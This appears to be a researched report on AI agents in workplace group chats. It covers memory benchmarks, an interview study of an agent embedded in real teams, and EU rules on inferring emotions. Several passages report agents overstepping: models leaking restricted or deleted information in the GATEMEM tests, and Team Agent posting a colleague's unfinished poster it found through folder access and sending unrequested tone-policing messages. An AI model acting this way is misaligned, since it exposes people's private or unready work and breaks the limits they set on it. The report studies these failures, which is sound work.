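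A model can also choose a rule to suit the group. Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2026), in *Consensus vs. Dissent*, trained a model on people's judgments of group recommendations. For each new group, the model predicted how fair, satisfying and agreeable each of six rules' results would seem, and picked the best. Then 284 people rated the results for 16 invented groups choosing restaurants, on a scale from −3 to 3. The model's picks scored 0.82 for fairness, compared with 0.61 for a rule under which members take turns choosing and 0.51 for a rule that picks the option with the highest total. Taking turns scored slightly higher than the model's picks on satisfaction, 0.70 to 0.68.

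The overall differences in fairness weren't statistically significant, but the model did clearly better than the highest-total rule in groups split into two camps, like the team of seven. But the raters were outsiders with nothing at stake, and a coworker who loses an argument may be less forgiving of an agent that picked the rule after seeing what everyone wanted.

### Shared memory

An agent can handle a disagreement well on Monday and still lose it when it saves a note. A note can lose track of who wanted what in four steps:

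1. The director writes "I'd like a status post every day", and the engineer agrees.
2. The memory software turns messages into short facts. In a private assistant, "prefers daily posts" is clear without a name because there is only one user.
3. In a channel, the software needs a subject for that sentence and writes "The team wants daily posts".
4. A coworker later writes that a weekly digest would be enough. Software designed for one user treats this as a change of mind, so it overwrites the first note or keeps both without saying who wanted which.

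The missing names lead to mistakes later. If the engineer leaves the team, the agent can't detect that daily posts have lost half their visible support. If the director mentions daily posts again, the agent may count this as new evidence of what the team wants. A coworker who reads the note may also wrongly conclude that nobody else prefers the digest.

In *GroupMemBench*, Yang, Lai and colleagues (2026) trace such failures to memory systems' origins in one-to-one chat. These systems use identity to keep users' stored memories separate, but not to interpret what each person in a group said. To test them on groups, they had GPT-5 write long workplace conversations in technology, healthcare, manufacturing and finance, then asked the systems questions on behalf of particular members. Some questions concerned a decision the group later changed, such as a deadline. Others used a word that means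 different things in different jobs, such as "token", which can be a piece of text or a login credential.

| Memory system | All questions | Changed decisions | Ambiguous words |
| :-- | --: | --: | --: |
| Hindsight | 46.0% | 17.8% | 37.7% |
| Keyword search of the original messages | 43.2% | 25.2% | 14.2% |
| HippoRAG | 39.7% | 27.1% | 30.2% |
| Mem0 | 25.7% | 4.7% | 11.3% |

Plain keyword search beat four of the five dedicated memory systems, probably because it left the original messages intact. Depending on the system, 41% to 79% of the questions answerable from the conversation were missed because the system didn't find the right message, and another 7% to 24% because it found the message but still answered wrongly. The scores understate how well the systems would do on ordinary questions, since the researchers kept only questions that a competent search-based agent had failed. They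 also built the memories with GPT-4o-mini, an old model, and a newer one might lose less.

The paper's introduction mentions incompatible preferences, but its questions about updates deal with decisions that the group changed. A system that kept only the latest statement would answer many of these questions correctly, but in an ongoing disagreement it would lose the views of whoever spoke first.

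*GATEMEM* (2026) tests whether an agent with shared memory gives information to the right people. Its 91 invented episodes take place in medical, office, education and household settings. In each, many people add to the same memory, and the agent must then answer legitimate requests, refuse people who aren't entitled to the information, and treat deleted information as gone. The overall score multiplies the success rates for the three tasks, so an agent can't make up for leaks by being helpful.

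In the office episodes, GPT-5.4 with the full history answered 89.6% of legitimate requests correctly. But it mishandled 33.9% of restricted requests, which it should have refused or answered only in part, and 4.5% of requests for deleted information. Its overall score, the product of the three success rates, was about 57%. A version that searched the history and also saw the access rules mishandled fewer restricted requests (19.9%) but correctly answered only 76.0% of legitimate ones, so its overall score was almost the same. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had the highest overall score in these episodes, 68% with the full history.

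Neither benchmark tests whether an agent remembers a disagreement. Du's study includes conflicting preferences, but they are all in the prompt, so the models don't have to remember them. Researchers could test this directly and fairly simply by showing an agent the ten cues from the team of seven, adding several weeks of unrelated messages, and then asking what the team wants. A good answer would name the two sides and mention that four people hadn't given a view.

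### A note that keeps the disagreement

To pass that test, the agent would need to save something like this:

| Field | Entry |
| :-- | :-- |
| Question | How often to post the team's status report |
| For daily posts | The director (three cues) and the outspoken engineer (five cues) |
| For a weekly digest | One coworker (two cues) |
| Not heard from | Four people |
| Standing | Open; nobody has decided |
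| Scope | Status reports in this channel |
| Dates | 2 to 13 November; check again in January |
| Sources | Links to the ten messages and reactions |

The names let the agent count each person once and correct the note when someone leaves or changes their mind. The dates show which views may be out of date. The scope keeps a preference about status reports from affecting incident reviews, and the links let coworkers check whether the agent understood them.

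The entry has about 60 words, compared with five in "The team wants daily posts". Five hundred entries of that length would total 30,000 words, which is little to store but a lot for a model to read before every reply. The agent could read only the "Question" line of each entry and open the full entry when its subject comes up. In *GATEMEM*'s office episodes, searching for relevant messages instead of reading the full history cut what GPT-4o-mini processed per question from about 7,600 tokens to 1,900.

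More elaborate memory isn't necessarily better. In GroupMemBench, building a memory for one of the four fields cost $0.31 to $51.04, depending on the system and the field, and the memory took up 0.69 to 8.63 gigabytes. Preparing the original messages for keyword search cost almost nothing. Links to those messages are therefore a cheap way to record who said what, as long as the messages still exist.

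Privacy is a more serious problem. A note that names dissenters is a searchable record of who disagreed with the director, and in Claude Tag, anyone in the channel can read the channel's notes. The coworker who asked for a digest did so publicly, but a message that scrolls out of sight after a day exposes them less than a note the agent consults for months.

Removing the names would protect people, but the agent couldn't update the count when someone changed their mind. It could store the names separately and show only totals, though totals can reveal who holds which view, just as poll results can. For a private poll, the safest course is probably to save the result, delete the individual votes, and poll again if the question comes up again.

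Telling the model to keep the names secret wouldn't be enough. In one of *GATEMEM*'s medical episodes, a family member asked whether a chart was the dermatology one or the one about a sexually transmitted infection, and two memory systems answered instead of refusing. A director could similarly ask, "Was it Maya who wanted the digest?" If the software never shows the model the names, the model can't confirm the guess.

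## What happened when an agent joined real teams

Real coworkers might start writing differently because an agent is reading, but tests of shared memory use invented coworkers, who never do. *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'* (Qadri, Denton and colleagues, 2026) reports what happened when developers at Google put an agent into more than 20 teams at a large technology company, including research, product and technical support teams.

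Team Agent had its own account and could read and write in group chats, documents, code repositories and the bug tracker. People could tag it, but it also acted unprompted. It might file a bug after reading a chat, schedule a meeting that people seemed to need, or send someone a private message about their tone. Its developers told it to be friendly and let it react with emoji. Each team had its own copy with its own memory, and anyone could add #NoAgent to a message to stop the agent from reading it. Over five months, people and the agent produced more than 41,000 conversational turns, and the agent wrote over 11,000 of them, or about a quarter.

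In June and July 2026, the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of the teams for about 45 minutes each. Eleven were software engineers. Four had used the agent for five months and four for a week.

Interviews like these can uncover misunderstandings that nobody thought to test for, but they can't show how common each one is, partly because the researchers deliberately recruited both people who liked the agent and people who didn't. The study had no comparison teams without an agent, and it relied on what people said rather than on changes in the chat logs. No one measured how often the agent was right about what a team wanted. Qadri and colleagues note that employees at this company were already keen to try new AI, so other workplaces might react differently. Some of the paper's coauthors built the agent, but researchers who hadn't worked on it ran and analysed the interviews, and the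 developers saw only the findings and anonymized quotes.

### What the agent did well

One participant called the agent a "lifesaver". People used it to keep track of changing projects, hand off administrative work and find connections between teams. It also found a bug in a way that one participant thought no human would have tried.

Some of the agent's successes helped people who tend to be overlooked in busy channels. One participant had posted a design document that got lost in the chat. A month later, a technical lead asked the agent for a good design document, and it found that one, which the participant's colleagues then approved. In a channel of 1,500 people, the agent suggested that two members who were monopolizing the discussion move to a thread. An agent that reads everything can evidently help counter participation bias, even though it is also subject to it.

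Qadri and colleagues conclude that the agent often missed what a conversation meant to the people in it, though it handled measurable features well. Noticing that two people are dominating a channel, for example, mostly requires counting their messages.

### What it misread

Team Agent sometimes mistook lively discussion for conflict. One participant described colleagues sharing views in a chat when the agent stepped in, named two sides and offered to set up a meeting, although they were happy to continue in the chat. Another pointed out that such an offer creates an obligation, because someone then has to turn down a meeting with a colleague even though neither of them wanted it. But a third was glad when the agent suggested a meeting to end a long back-and-forth.

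This is a problem for people who want agents to ask about disagreements, because an agent has to recognize a disagreement before it can ask about it. One that sees disagreement where there is none will interrupt people who are still thinking aloud. It might also save "the team is split on reports" when two coworkers were only listing options.

The agent also took sarcasm literally. After one sarcastic joke, it sent a private message objecting to the language and the mood. If it had kept a note about that conversation, it might have recorded hostility that nobody felt.

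The agent made a different kind of error when it treated old and unfinished documents as current. One participant said it cited stale notes as if they were "the law of the land". In another case, it commented on shared documents wherever one version differed from the next, and developers spent part of a morning checking differences that turned out not to be errors. It also turned informal brainstorming into documents that nobody opened. Each of these mistakes resembles saving a preference as a decision, because the agent gave something provisional more authority than the team had given it.

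Knowing people's ranks didn't help the agent work out who did which work. It tagged a vice-president in 16 engineering bugs, apparently because it assumed that anyone in the team's space might work on them. An agent that followed a list of authority levels could make the same mistake unless the list also included each person's job.

Access permissions were an equally poor guide to what the agent should share. When a colleague asked how a poster was going, its author replied that it was looking good and that they couldn't wait to show everyone. Most people would infer that the poster wasn't ready. The agent found the file in the team's folder and posted a link to it.

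The agent's own emoji reactions added to the confusion. People on these teams used reactions to show that they had noticed a message or dealt with it, and one participant said the agent's reactions could "muddle the waters". An agent that learns from emoji can easily exclude its own, but it is harder to remove their effect on other people's reactions.

### Coworkers who want opposite things from the agent

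Participants disagreed about how the agent itself should behave:

| Behaviour | Some participants | Other participants |
| :-- | :-- | :-- |
| Joking, chatting and using emoji | Trusted it more, or thought it brought people closer | Wanted an impersonal tool |
| Pushing back on people's work | Wanted it to challenge them and chase unfinished tasks | Disliked taking direction from an agent |
| Commenting on someone's conduct | Thought it could encourage better behaviour | Thought only a manager should do this |
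| Using what it learns in private | Wanted it to use private context tactfully, as a good programme manager would | Feared it would repeat a small group's discussions to a large one |

One manager could see a use for an agent that told them when they had behaved badly in the chat and no colleague was willing to say so. Others did not want an agent to judge them at all.

The interviews don't show how often members of the same team wanted opposite things, because the 17 people came from 11 teams. When teammates do want opposite things, the team has to choose one tone for the shared chat, because a joke there reaches everyone.

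One participant compared the agent to an intern with nine people telling it what to do. Ranking the nine would help only partly, because they also couldn't see what the agent did with an instruction. The same participant had told the agent to respond less, and it agreed, but the participant had no idea where in its memory the change was stored. A colleague who wanted more responses would have had trouble finding the instruction, let alone contesting it.

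Even a signed consent form, a much clearer signal than a 👍, may not reflect what someone wants. Every team member signed one before the agent joined, yet one participant described it as "thrust upon us". Another didn't remember anyone on the team agreeing to private messages, although the agent could send them only to people listed as having agreed. People may sign because a manager or an enthusiastic colleague wants the agent.

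Several participants wanted the agent to earn autonomy gradually, as a new employee would. One team gave it only low-stakes tasks in the team's internal chats, where colleagues could correct its mistakes. A team could similarly have the agent spend a few weeks showing people what it thinks they want before it acts on those inferences unprompted.

### Five weeks with an AI teammate

Few studies have followed groups with an AI teammate for long. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) cite a review of 62 studies of people learning with AI, most of which tested an intervention only once. They put an agent called Alex Ivy into 17 teams of undergraduates, who chatted for about ten minutes a week over five weeks. In nine teams, the agent challenged quick agreement. In the other eight, it invited quiet members to speak and acknowledged points that others had ignored, but offered no solutions.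 The researchers analysed data from 48 students in four of the sessions.

Students rated the supportive agent as less helpful than the challenging one in every session, and some described the supportive agent as an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". But teams with the supportive agent started lower and finished higher in students' ratings of how well their team combined ideas and dealt with disagreements. This doesn't prove that inviting quiet members to speak worked. The teams that found their agent least helpful tended to improve most, so students may have bonded over their irritation with it.

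Early reactions would have been a poor guide for an agent that learned from them. Helpfulness ratings rose in sessions where the agent said more, and the agent that drew out quiet members got the lower ratings. An agent trained on these ratings would probably learn to talk more and to stop asking quiet members what they thought.

The students' replies to the agent also contained less agreement, less social language and fewer exclamation marks than their messages to one another. They seemed to use more social language with the supportive agent than with the challenging one from the first session, though this difference was only marginally significant. So if an embedded agent compared the engineer's terse replies to it with a colleague's cheerful messages to the team, it might wrongly infer that the engineer was less enthusiastic, when the two were just writing to different audiences.

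These were short student exercises, and every team had an agent, so the study can't show how people would have behaved without one. Nixon and colleagues report that in earlier single-session experiments, adding an AI teammate changed how people took part and weakened their sense of belonging.

### Does being watched change the cues?

Several of the people Qadri and colleagues interviewed said the agent had changed how they or their coworkers communicated. One said it felt like "big brother". Another, after learning that the agent sent private messages about tone, felt a need to be "super positive all the time" so that it wouldn't complain. A third thought the team might be using its chat less since the agent arrived. Some people had set up private chats without the agent, in one case to discuss hiring and in another to have a space of their own.

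These accounts matter for inference because an agent that learned what cues meant before it arrived, or from other teams, may now misread them. Suppose that 60% of people who liked a report's format used to comment positively on it, as did 20% of people who disliked it. At those rates, an agent that saw a 50% chance that someone liked the format would be right to raise it to 75% after that person commented positively.

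Now suppose that people who dislike the format feel pressure to sound cheerful and write positive comments 50% of the time. The same comment then justifies only 55% confidence. If the agent still uses the old rates, it will become more confident that people are happy, even though their comments are now less informative.

Private chats bias the evidence in another way. Imagine that a team makes 20 favourable and 20 critical remarks about its reports each month. If half of the critical remarks move to a chat the agent can't read, it will see 20 favourable and 10 critical ones. Approval will seem to have risen from half to two-thirds, though nobody has changed their mind. These data are missing not at random, and the agent itself caused the gap. Propensity weighting won't repair the count, since the agent can't see how much criticism has moved. (If people move only their discussions of hiring,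 the estimate for status reports stays as it was.)

One participant described a "bystander effect". When the agent reacted to a request for help, colleagues assumed somebody was dealing with it and said nothing, even though the agent wasn't helping. This could mislead an agent that reads silence as indifference. If a coworker asked whether anyone else found the daily posts too frequent and the agent added a 👀, the others might leave the question to the agent. The agent might then take the lack of replies to mean that nobody else minded.

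It isn't clear how much of the change came from being watched and how much from being corrected. The participant who tried to sound positive was worried about the agent's complaints, so an agent that read the channel without coaching anyone might have less effect. Qadri and colleagues note that Team Agent collected and stored data much as the company's email and chat systems did. They think people became concerned about surveillance because the agent took part in conversations and presented itself as a colleague. Visibility doesn't always affect behaviour. When X hid the names of people who liked posts, their likes hardly changed.

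Even so, people seem to dislike monitoring by software in particular. In a 2024 paper that Qadri and colleagues cite, Schlund and Zitek reported that algorithmic surveillance reduced people's sense of autonomy and increased their resistance compared with surveillance by humans. People could easily resist an agent that learns from their reactions by holding them back or, as the theory of strategic signalling predicts, by giving misleading ones.

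A company could measure these effects by introducing an agent to different teams in randomly chosen months. Researchers would compare how often people disagreed in the channel before and after the agent arrived, and survey their views privately in both periods. If the agent makes people guarded, the gap between what they say privately and what they write in the channel should grow. Turning on the tone coaching for only half of the teams would help separate the effect of being corrected from the effect of being observed. Somebody other than the agent should run the private survey, because people who avoid the agent in chat may not be frank with it in a survey.

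### What EU law allows an agent to infer

European Union law also restricts which cues an agent may use. The AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the Bundesnetzagentur, a German regulator.

The ban, in Article 5(1)(f), doesn't mention voices or faces. Read alone, it could cover an agent that decides from a written message that the engineer is annoyed. However, the Act elsewhere defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that uses biometric data, which means data from technical measurement of someone's body or behaviour. The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* apply the same limit to the ban, for consistency with the Act's other rules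 on emotion recognition. On that reading, it works like this:

| What the agent infers an employee's emotions from | Does the ban apply? |
| :-- | :-- |
| The words of a message | No |
| An emoji reaction | Probably not, though the guidelines don't discuss emoji |
| The rhythm of someone's typing | Yes |
| A voice or face on a video call | Yes |

The guidelines exclude from the ban any inference that doesn't use biometric data, and their example for written text is a system that judges the tone of an article. So the private messages about tone that seem to have made some of Team Agent's users guarded would also be excluded, as long as the agent relied on what people had written.

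Under the guidelines, however, companies may not use AI to monitor a hybrid team's emotional tone from voices and images on video calls, even to prevent conflict. Software may register that someone smiled or raised their voice, but not infer that the person is happy or angry. The ban still applies if the emotion is called an "attitude", and the medical exception doesn't cover looking for signs of burnout. Learning from listeners' facial expressions, as Lee, Park and colleagues did with recorded conversations, would therefore probably be illegal in an EU workplace if the system inferred how employees felt.

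If a director says on a call that they want daily posts, an agent may infer that preference, because a preference isn't an emotion. It is much harder to defend an agent that infers from a coworker's voice that they are fed up with daily posts, even if it records only that they would like a digest. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points to a related uncertainty about systems that read emotions as a secondary function, such as software that mainly transcribes meetings. An embedded agent that joins calls could well be one of these.

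According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the guidelines aren't binding and the EU's Court of Justice gives the authoritative interpretation, so the court could read the ban more broadly than the guidelines do. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to add bans on AI systems that produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but it didn't change the emotion ban or the definition of emotion recognition.

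Some systems that the ban doesn't cover count as high-risk, which brings duties such as human oversight. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) also limit the high-risk category for emotion recognition to biometric data, so reading the mood of a chat wouldn't put an agent in that category. But the agent might still be high-risk because of how the company uses its notes. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions, even when a human makes the final choice. If the director consulted the agent's record of who had objected before deciding on promotions, the agent could count as high-risk even though the company bought it to write status reports. Arthur Cox, a law firm, says the EU has moved the deadline for complying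 with the duties on such systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

Data-protection law already applies, and it covers more than biometric data. In a 2022 case that the Future of Privacy Forum describes, Hungary's data-protection authority ordered Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in voice recordings. The authority treated the recordings as ordinary personal data and said employees needed separate consideration because of their subordinate position. That reasoning could extend to an agent that judges employees' moods from their messages. The AI Act also lets member states keep or adopt stronger worker protections, so the limits may vary between coworkers in the same channel.
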